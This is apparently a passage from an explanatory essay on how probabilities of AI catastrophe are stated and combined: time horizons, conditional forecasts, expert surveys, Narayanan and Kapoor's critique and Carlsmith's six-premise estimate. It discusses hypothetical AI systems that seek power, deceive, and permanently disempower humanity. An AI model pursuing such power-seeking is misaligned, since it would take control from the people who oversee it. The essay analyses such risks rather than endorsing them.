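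Changing the definition of the milestone moved the date even further. The date for a 50% chance was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation, almost 70 years later than when it was about automating every task. The task question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which the occupation question did not, and the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Adamczewski recommends combining the results of the two questions and never reporting a single year. In his own summary, the median expert puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, which at least shows how spread out the forecast is.

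The survey also tested the effect of a time limit. Researchers, again at random, received one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version set a limit of 100 years and the other two set no limit.

| Version of the question, 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
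| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Caused by future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Adding the time limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points, a difference that could well be due to chance because the answers varied so much. Researchers may place nearly all the risk within the next century, which would make sense if they expect machines to outperform people at everything by about 2047. When the question gives no date, they may also assume one of their own, perhaps the lifetimes of their children. Or they may have paid little attention to the wording. Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is included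 in the second and so cannot be more probable.

None of this shows what the same people would have said about the next ten years. In January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. If the 5% covers 100 years at a constant rate, it comes to 0.05% a year, about a twentieth of the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's estimate. A reader who compared only the two percentages would have thought him about twice as worried as his field.

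In a later round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved forward to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098. The median answer to the undated question about extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Taken literally, a higher answer to a question with no time limit means that researchers think the catastrophe is more likely to happen at all. But if they had their own time limit in mind, they may only think it will happen sooner. Any count of years from these answers should start in December 2024, when researchers gave them, which was well before the events that alarmed so many researchers in 2026.

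Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later put the undated question word for word to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have published. This 10% does not support Hubinger's, because the models were not asked about a ten-year period.

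A date is easy to include. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, 60–80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 4–7% a year. The date lets us compare this with Hubinger's yearly risk, which is several times lower, though part of the difference must come from the professors' broader event.

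### A risk that belongs to an event

A steady yearly rate fits some of the harms AI might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the two gives 31% by 2035, which implies a yearly rate of just under 4% both before and after that date. Accidents should roughly follow this pattern, since a power grid or a hospital system can fail in any year.

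Many people who fear an AI takeover think the danger lies in a single transition, the arrival of superintelligence. They think the risk will be small until then, and small again afterwards if the transition goes well. They may have an estimate of how likely the transition is to go badly but no idea when it will come. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation carries a 5% risk of death before anyone has set a date for it. On this view, insisting on a date forces people to add a guess about the speed of AI progress to their estimate, which makes the estimate worse.

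The objection is valid, so the constant rate can't be read as a description of what will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% within ten years because they think superintelligence will most likely arrive around 2032. The risk might be 0.1% in 2027 and 4% in 2032, so the average of about 1% a year would be too high for 2027 and too low for 2032.

But the surgeon's 5% does have a time limit. It usually means death within a set number of days of the operation. A forecaster can do the same by tying the horizon to an event, as in "within ten years of superintelligence". Christiano did this in 2023 when he counted deaths within ten years of powerful AI. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did something similar in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if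 AI matched top human researchers by 2027. (METR is better known for its task horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a set success rate. That is a measure of ability and has nothing to do with the period a forecast covers.)

The AI Impacts surveys provide some evidence that people can judge when high-level machine intelligence will arrive separately from what will follow. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for its arrival moved from 2061 to 2047. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers' median estimate of the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically stayed at 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within 30 years.

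A forecast of what happens once superintelligence is built must be combined with a forecast of when it will be built before anybody can act on it. Two people might both give a 20% chance that superintelligence, once built, quickly leads to catastrophe. If one thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives within ten years and the other thinks 5%, then the first person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by that route within ten years is 10%, and the second's is 1%. A government deciding what to do this year needs to know which of them to believe.

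A forecast that starts from an event, such as the arrival of superintelligence, may also lack a clear starting date. People may argue for years about whether a system is superintelligent, and a gradual handover of control has no obvious starting point. A forecast that starts at superintelligence would also leave out earlier deaths, such as those from an AI-designed pathogen that a terrorist could release. Forecasters who expect one dangerous transition would do best to give the probability that it goes badly, the probability that it happens by a stated year, and the total probability of catastrophe by that year, including catastrophes from other causes.

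### Risk per century and risk over all time

Some people leave out the date because they mean the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized people who discuss existential risk for confusing risk per century with risk over all time, which can differ greatly.

If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is less than one in 30,000. So someone who thinks the risk will stay at 10% per century has to regard eventual extinction as practically certain. By contrast, someone who gives a total risk of 10% over the next million years implies an average risk of only about one in 95,000 per century. That is a very optimistic view, but a listener who hears only "10%" would have no way to know that.

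The confusion matters most when people calculate the value of making humanity safer. Suppose a new safety technique halves this century's risk from 10% to 5%, while every later century stays at 10%. The chance of surviving ten centuries rises only from 35% to 37%, because most of the total risk comes from later centuries. It would therefore be wrong to credit the technique with half of everything humanity might achieve in the far future.

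This changes if the danger is temporary. If humanity faces one hazardous period and the risk afterwards is close to zero, halving the risk in that period removes nearly half of the total risk. Philosophers call the idea that the danger is temporary the time of perils hypothesis, and the belief in a single dangerous transition to superintelligence is a version of it. Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds for the hypothesis. Anyone who relies on it should explain why the danger would end, since even a superintelligence that treated humans well would not automatically prevent every later catastrophe. Gowers's estimate of eight million lives does not depend on the hypothesis, because he counted only about as many people as are alive today.

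## The condition: what the probability assumes

Most probabilities of AI catastrophe depend on an assumption about the future. Anyone who relies on the time of perils hypothesis, for example, assumes that the danger will end, and their probability means little to a listener who doesn't know this. Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years was for a world with no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so someone who expects governments to step in could accept his figure and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

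A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else, the condition, is true. An unconditional, or overall, probability makes no such assumption and weights every possible future by how likely it is. One rule joins the two:

overall probability = (probability if the condition holds × chance that it holds) + (probability if it fails × chance that it fails)

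Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments do nothing about AI during Williams's three years. The first part of the sum is then 70% × 50%, or 35%. The second part depends on the probability of catastrophe if governments do act, which can't be worked out from the 70% alone. The second part would be zero if government action removed the danger completely, and another 35% if that action made no difference. Williams's figure is therefore compatible with any overall probability from 35% to 70%, or more if government action could make things worse.

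The rule can also be used to find inconsistent forecasts, because an overall probability cannot be higher than the highest of its conditional probabilities or lower than the lowest. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in this way. They invited people to revise when their forecasts for separate scenarios conflicted with their overall forecast, which interviewers rarely do when someone gives a p(doom).

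### Conditions that go unsaid

The most common unstated condition is that somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. A speaker who is sure this will happen has no reason to mention it, because for them the conditional and overall probabilities are the same. For a listener who thinks it has a 20% chance, the two probabilities differ greatly. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in their pilot survey by stating the condition in the question. A superforecaster who thought it far-fetched that AI would match top human researchers by 2027 could still say what would follow if it did.

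Some forecasts assume that AI developers will keep using current methods. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano based his warning of an AI takeover partly on what current training methods do to models, so a better method would remove some of his reasons for the warning.

Other estimates, like Williams's, assume that governments do nothing new, which is less likely to hold than it sounds. In mid-2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the institute's criteria for such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models.

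Forecasters may also assume that progress is fast. This condition is related to the one that governments don't act, since a government that blocks releases probably slows progress too. If fast progress and government inaction each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% only if the two are independent. It could be as high as 50% if they always occur together.

### Slow and rapid progress

How much the pace of progress matters is a question that the institute put to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of the survey. The event was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered once for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and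 physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All six figures are conditional. To get an overall probability, a reader has to add their own estimate of how likely each scenario is. Take 2050, and suppose that progress has a 30% chance of being rapid and a 70% chance of being slow. These weights are invented. The overall probability is then

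(5% × 0.3) + (1% × 0.7) = 2.2%

With a 60% chance of rapid progress, the overall probability rises to 3.4%. Two people who agree with the median expert about both scenarios can therefore differ, with one person's overall probability 1.5 times the other's, because one expects AI to improve faster.

A disagreement about the danger itself can matter more. Someone who puts the risk under rapid progress at 20% instead of 5% gets an overall probability of 6.7% with the original weights, a bigger increase than doubling the chance of rapid progress produced. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run state of the US economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. The same may not hold for catastrophes, but asking for conditional forecasts would show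 whether it does.

Karger and colleagues also described a third scenario, moderate progress, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 thought it the most likely of the three, giving it 47.4% on average, compared with 38.6% for slow progress and 14.0% for rapid. If the risk under moderate progress is between the panel's 1% and 5%, these weights give an overall risk by 2050 of between 1.6% and 3.5%, so omitting the moderate scenario alone makes the answer uncertain by about a factor of two. This range is rough because it combines economists' weights with AI experts' risk estimates.

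The three scenarios also do not cover every possibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four broad classes of scenario for 2030, developed by the OECD, and treats all of them as plausible. In one, progress stalls, which is slower than in any scenario the panel considered.

The weights must be probabilities of the scenarios themselves, which are easy to confuse with other quantities. In an earlier wave, the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the world best matched the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, but later corrected its wording. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, showed how much a forecast of the world can differ from a forecast of the panel's verdict. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would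 recognize it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. By the same rule as before, this panelist should give a 36% probability to a verdict of "rapid".

The conditions in the table cover AI progress only up to 2030, but the forecasts run to 2100. AI that improves slowly until 2030 could improve very quickly in 2035, so the 2% in the slow row is not the risk if progress stays slow until 2100.

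Slowing AI down would also not necessarily divide the risk by five. The conditional probability is the risk we should expect if we learn that progress was rapid, and we would learn other things along with that, for example that no government had managed to restrain the companies. Some of the extra risk may come from those other things. Still, the panelists did think that speed itself was dangerous. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written comments that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

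The condition also affects how AI compares with other dangers. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI if progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow.

### Business as usual

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts and found a more than 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of 24 risks. These probabilities depended on an assumption about policy. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They did this three times between September and November 2025.

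The experts rated each risk under two conditions. "Business as usual" meant that organizations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures specific to AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" meant that they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under the second condition, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

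| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between AI developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

A government can use this pair of numbers much more easily than a single overall probability, because the difference between the columns is the panel's estimate of what ordinary precautions would achieve. For three of these four risks, the difference is nine or ten percentage points. The estimate is loose because the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also did not ask how likely either condition was, so the study contains no overall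 probability for any of the risks.

It also contains no probability that at least one of the catastrophes happens. The figures imply only that this probability is at least 21.5% under business as usual. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but these risks can't be combined that way. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows, and one disaster could set off another.

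News coverage of the study tended to omit the condition or mention it late. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened by giving one-in-five odds that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions". It stated only further down that these odds assumed companies and organizations would stay on their current course. Axios also wrote that the chances remained above 10% with mitigations, which is wrong for two of the five risks it listed, competitive dynamics and false information. The trade publication IDM put no condition in its headline, "AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn".

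Like the journalists, one of the institutions behind the study first gave the 10% without a condition. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), added "If no action is taken to reduce risk" only afterwards. That wording slightly overstates the condition, because business as usual includes the precautions that companies and governments already take. The study's own conclusion repeats the finding about 18 of 24 risks without the business-as-usual condition.

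Leaving out the condition makes the forecast more alarming and less useful. "There is a 21% chance of catastrophe" sounds like bad luck that people can't prevent. Adding that the chance is 21% if we carry on as we are, but 12% if we take sensible precautions, gives people a reason to take them.

### If anyone builds it

The best-known claim about AI and extinction is also conditional. It is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. The title includes no date and no prediction that anyone will build superintelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes the book as arguing that creating superintelligent AI would likely lead to human extinction. Read literally, the title means a conditional probability of 100%, while "likely" could mean 60%.

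Suppose a reader finishes the book convinced that extinction is 95% likely if anyone builds superintelligence, and ignores every other way AI could kill everyone. If this reader also thinks there is a 90% chance somebody builds it by 2050, their overall probability of extinction by then is about 86%. If they instead expect a treaty to hold and put the chance of somebody building it at 10%, their overall probability is 9.5%. The second figure looks moderate, even though the reader still thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

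Another person might also reach 9.5% by thinking that superintelligence is certain to arrive and will probably be safe. These two people agree about p(doom) but disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. The first should make defending the treaty a top priority, while the second might see it as a waste of effort and prefer to spend the money on safety research.

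The main argument against p(doom) is that a single number mixes how dangerous the technology is with whether people will stop it. Yudkowsky dislikes the term, although lists of p(doom) estimates usually put his near the top. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would show how they think the danger works, which a percentage cannot do.

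His question leaves open who would adopt the policy and who would enforce it. Several measures might also work together when none is enough alone. And since no policy reduces the risk to zero, the person answering needs to know whether "prevent" means reducing it to 10% or to one in a million, so the answer still depends on a probability. It seems simpler to keep p(doom) but give two figures, one for the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and one for the overall risk.

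The first of these figures is open to a different objection, which is that "present techniques" may not be the ones used to build superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether the new techniques will be safe. Suppose the risk is 90% with present techniques and 30% with their replacements, and there is a 40% chance that present techniques are still in use when somebody builds superintelligence. The risk from superintelligence is then 54%, so quoting the 90% as a forecast would greatly exaggerate it. The figure for present techniques could instead understate the risk if the new ones were harder to understand or control. The objection is weaker for people who expect superintelligence within a year or two, because there would be little time to replace present techniques.

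### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An engineer warns that a bridge will probably collapse within a year. The city closes it and replaces the cracked girders, and the bridge is still standing ten years later. People who remember only the warning may decide that the engineer was wrong, though the bridge survived because the city acted on the warning. Such a forecast is self-defeating, since believing it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

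Forecasts of AI catastrophe could easily fail in the same way, and many forecasters hope theirs will. In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some panelists doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill 10% of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A published probability could also lead to such rules if enough people took it seriously.

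Anyone who publishes an overall probability therefore has to account for how people will react to it. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody acts and 2% if people do, and that each percentage point in the published forecast makes action four percentage points more likely. Publishing 20% makes the chance of action 80%, which lowers the risk to 5.6%. Publishing 5.6% instead makes the chance of action only about 22%, which leaves the risk at about 16%. The only forecast that equals the risk after publication is about 11.6%.

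Sometimes any overall probability a forecaster publishes will be wrong because of how people respond to it. Suppose everybody acts on a forecast of 10% or more and nobody acts on a lower one. A forecast below 10% then leaves the risk at 20%, and a forecast of 10% or more cuts it to 2%. A conditional forecast of "20% if nobody acts, 2% if people do" stays true however people respond.

If an engineer says a bridge will probably collapse within a year unless somebody repairs it, and somebody does, the bridge's survival does not show that the forecast was wrong. But a condition can also excuse a bad forecast. Someone who predicts disaster unless the government acts can claim, after almost any new law, that the law prevented it. Forecasters can make this excuse harder to use by saying in advance what would count as action and giving the probability of disaster both with and without that action.

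## Basis in past cases, step-by-step arguments and models

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts still has to explain why the figure is 20% and not 2%. That explanation is the basis of the forecast. Stating it lets a critic find the step they dispute, change its value and see how much the probability moves, instead of only answering with another number.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at 10%. Anna has studied 20 encounters between a technologically advanced society and a weaker one, and in two of them the weaker society died out. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, a 40% chance that humans then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that losing control kills everyone. Multiplying the three gives 10%.

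If researchers discover a training method that halves the chance of losing control, Ben's probability drops to 5%. Anna's stays at 10% unless she decides that the encounters she used are no longer a good comparison. If a historian then shows that two more of the weaker societies died out, Anna's probability doubles, but Ben has no reason to change his.

### Past cases

Anna's 20 encounters are a reference class, the group of past cases with which a forecaster compares an event. Her two in twenty is the base rate, or how often the event happened in that group. Car insurers also estimate risk from a reference class, and might start with all the drivers in a city and then narrow the group to those of a certain age. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an insurer's estimates might vary by 20%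 depending on which data it uses, which is accurate enough for insurance.

With human extinction, the choice of reference class matters far more. Humanity has never died out, so the base rate is zero in every class, but a forecast of exactly zero would be too confident. Laplace's rule of succession is a common correction. If an event has happened s times in n cases, its chance of happening in the next case under this rule is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The table applies the rule to three possible reference classes. The count of technologies is only a round number.

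| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since modern humans appeared | 30,000 | 0 | 0.003% for the next decade |
| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% for AI |
| Transformations of the whole economy (farming and industry) | 2 | 0 | 25% for AI |

The highest estimate is about 7,500 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same fact, that humanity is still here. The 25% depends very little on history, because Laplace's rule gives 50% before any cases are counted, and two cases are too few to change that much. The 0.003% is based on many decades, but almost all of them passed without computers, so they mostly show how well humans survive natural dangers. People also can't observe their own species' extinction, so survivors would find a perfect record whether they had been safe all along or very lucky.

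### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with past cases, a deduction from an accepted theory, or personal judgment backed by a good track record. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI. They oppose using these extinction probabilities in policy, though they don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability or to research on forecasting. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing open AI models, must justify the restriction to those people, and that a guess doesn't justify it.

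In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they call today's estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They want policymakers to recognize that, unlike almost every other forecast they receive, these estimates do not come from a validated model or method. They also clarify that they do not expect safety advocates to give up probabilities. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

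They argue that the usual comparisons with past cases, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, has argued that even events that look unique belong to some reference class. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could compare it with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from treaties or forced changes of currency. Forecasters also had some success with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The crowd's probability on the website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion.

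Narayanan and Kapoor reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that extinction by AI is much further from past experience than any war or currency crisis. The table above supports them, since its reference classes disagree by a factor of thousands, which is too much to produce a trustworthy number. Although nobody has a base rate for extinction by AI, past cases can still help estimate how governments would respond to a frightening accident, because there are many examples of governments responding or failing to respond to one.

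Their second point, that no theory exists from which to deduce the risk, is the hardest to answer. They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Together, these give a probability for a catastrophe that no human has seen. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents with a wide range of goals will seek power, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges that many of these theorems face. Still, if governments could act only on forecasts as well founded as the asteroid one, they could not prepare for wars either.

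The remaining basis is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill on short-range questions carries over to forecasting extinction. They also point out that ordinary scoring would hardly reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

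Those figures are so large because the two forecasters give identical answers about every event with a probability above 1%, and these answers obscure their differences on smaller risks. Checking only those smaller risks would reveal the exaggeration much sooner. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is about 5%, so if a forecaster gave 1% to all 300 and none happened, we would have reason to suspect exaggeration. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against hundreds of cases, however, so it remains doubtful whether skill at forecasting other events carries over to extinction.

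### The number a policy implies

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they believe such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be so confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They also use numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist. That puts their threshold for optimism at about 0.015%.

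A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion a year and cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth. If each life is valued at $1 million, the catastrophe would cost $800 trillion, so the rule pays for itself when the yearly risk is above 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below that level.

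A doctoral researcher whose emails Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter recommends starting from such thresholds, because p(doom) matters only when it could change a decision. It is also easier to judge whether a risk is above or below 1 in 8,000 than to choose an exact figure. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when billions of lives are at stake, this calculation can make even a 1% guess seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. A government might also reject the rule because it doubts the rule would reduce the risk at all, in which case its decision is no guide to the size of the risk.

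Their essay is a good reason not to base a law on an unexplained 10% estimate, but a weaker reason to ignore a forecast that comes with its reasoning. They themselves ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind their numbers.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known forecast of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

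He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They understand fairly accurately what they could gain by holding power over people. He calls these "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is why he can multiply them.

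| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Groups of specialized systems may do the same work |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove the tendency |
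| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may serve as a warning |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may regain control after so much damage |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AIs might create a good future |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for cases in which AI systems take power even though one of the premises is false, for example because somebody builds them out of curiosity rather than for gain. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57% would be enough to bring the product above 10%.

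Small changes to the premises add up quickly. Adding ten percentage points to each of them, with the last capped at 100%, gives

75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100% = 12.7%

Subtracting ten points from each premise's probability gives 1.6%. Two people could therefore be within 20 points of each other on every premise, a small disagreement on questions like these, and reach conclusions that differ almost eightfold. When Carlsmith used his own low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

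The calculation also shows which arguments could change the total most. If he were certain of premise 6, the total would rise only to 5.4%, whereas ten more percentage points on premise 3 or premise 5 would raise it to 6.4%. A debate about whether rule by AIs might be good for the universe would therefore hardly affect the total.

Readers can update the estimate themselves. Businesses already use AI agents to compare insurance plans and negotiate with suppliers, the Los Angeles Times reports, and someone impressed by this might now treat the first two premises as certain. The other four probabilities already assume that the first two premises are true, so they can stay the same, and their product is 9.9%. But Carlsmith averaged over every year until 2070. If APS systems arrive within a few years, researchers will have had much less time to learn how to make them safe, which would be a reason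 to raise the probability of premise 3 as well.

Other researchers have used the premises to organize evidence and opinions. The *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their own rough probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the claims it examines to his premises one by one.

### Finding the disputed step

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he put his own probabilities into a shorter version of the argument from an appendix to Carlsmith's report. The last column of the table shows Carlsmith's total when one of his figures is replaced by Soares's.

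| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about when such systems will arrive, but this explains little of the gap between their estimates. Most of it comes from what they expect to happen once people are using unsafe systems. Carlsmith expects accidents that frighten people into acting before it is too late, and notes that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction though they were much smaller disasters than a world war. Soares thinks there will be few useful warnings, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage will probably be able to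 kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. He describes it as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, after which governments still did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

The disagreement between 5% and 77% depends heavily on how each man expects societies to respond to disasters, and both argue from past cases. This partly answers Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, who calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because they all involve untestable assumptions (Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026). Nobody can test whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity without letting it happen. But researchers can gather evidence on how societies respond to warnings, including what companies and governments do after incidents like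 the attack on Hugging Face.

### The multiple-stage objection

Soares also objects to the method, arguing that people who want to sound reasonable tend to give every step a probability near 50%. An argument with n steps then comes out at around 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. Three steps give 12.5%, and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the number of steps strongly influenced it.

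Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, told in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

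Trump's victory does not prove that 2% was too low, since improbable things sometimes happen. Arbital places the mistake in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than anyone would have said in advance. People find it hard to change their minds that much about something they are only imagining. There can also be more than one way to succeed. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates.

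A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the world is either careless or careful with AI, and both are equally likely. Catastrophe takes three steps. In a careless world each has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. The first step therefore has a 50% chance overall. But if it happens, the chance that the world is careless rises from 50% to 90%, which makes the chance of the second step 82%. If that happens too, the world is almost certainly careless, and the third step has an 89% chance. The correct calculation is

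50% × 82% × 89% = 36.5%

Someone who gave all three steps 50% would get 12.5%, about a third of the right answer.

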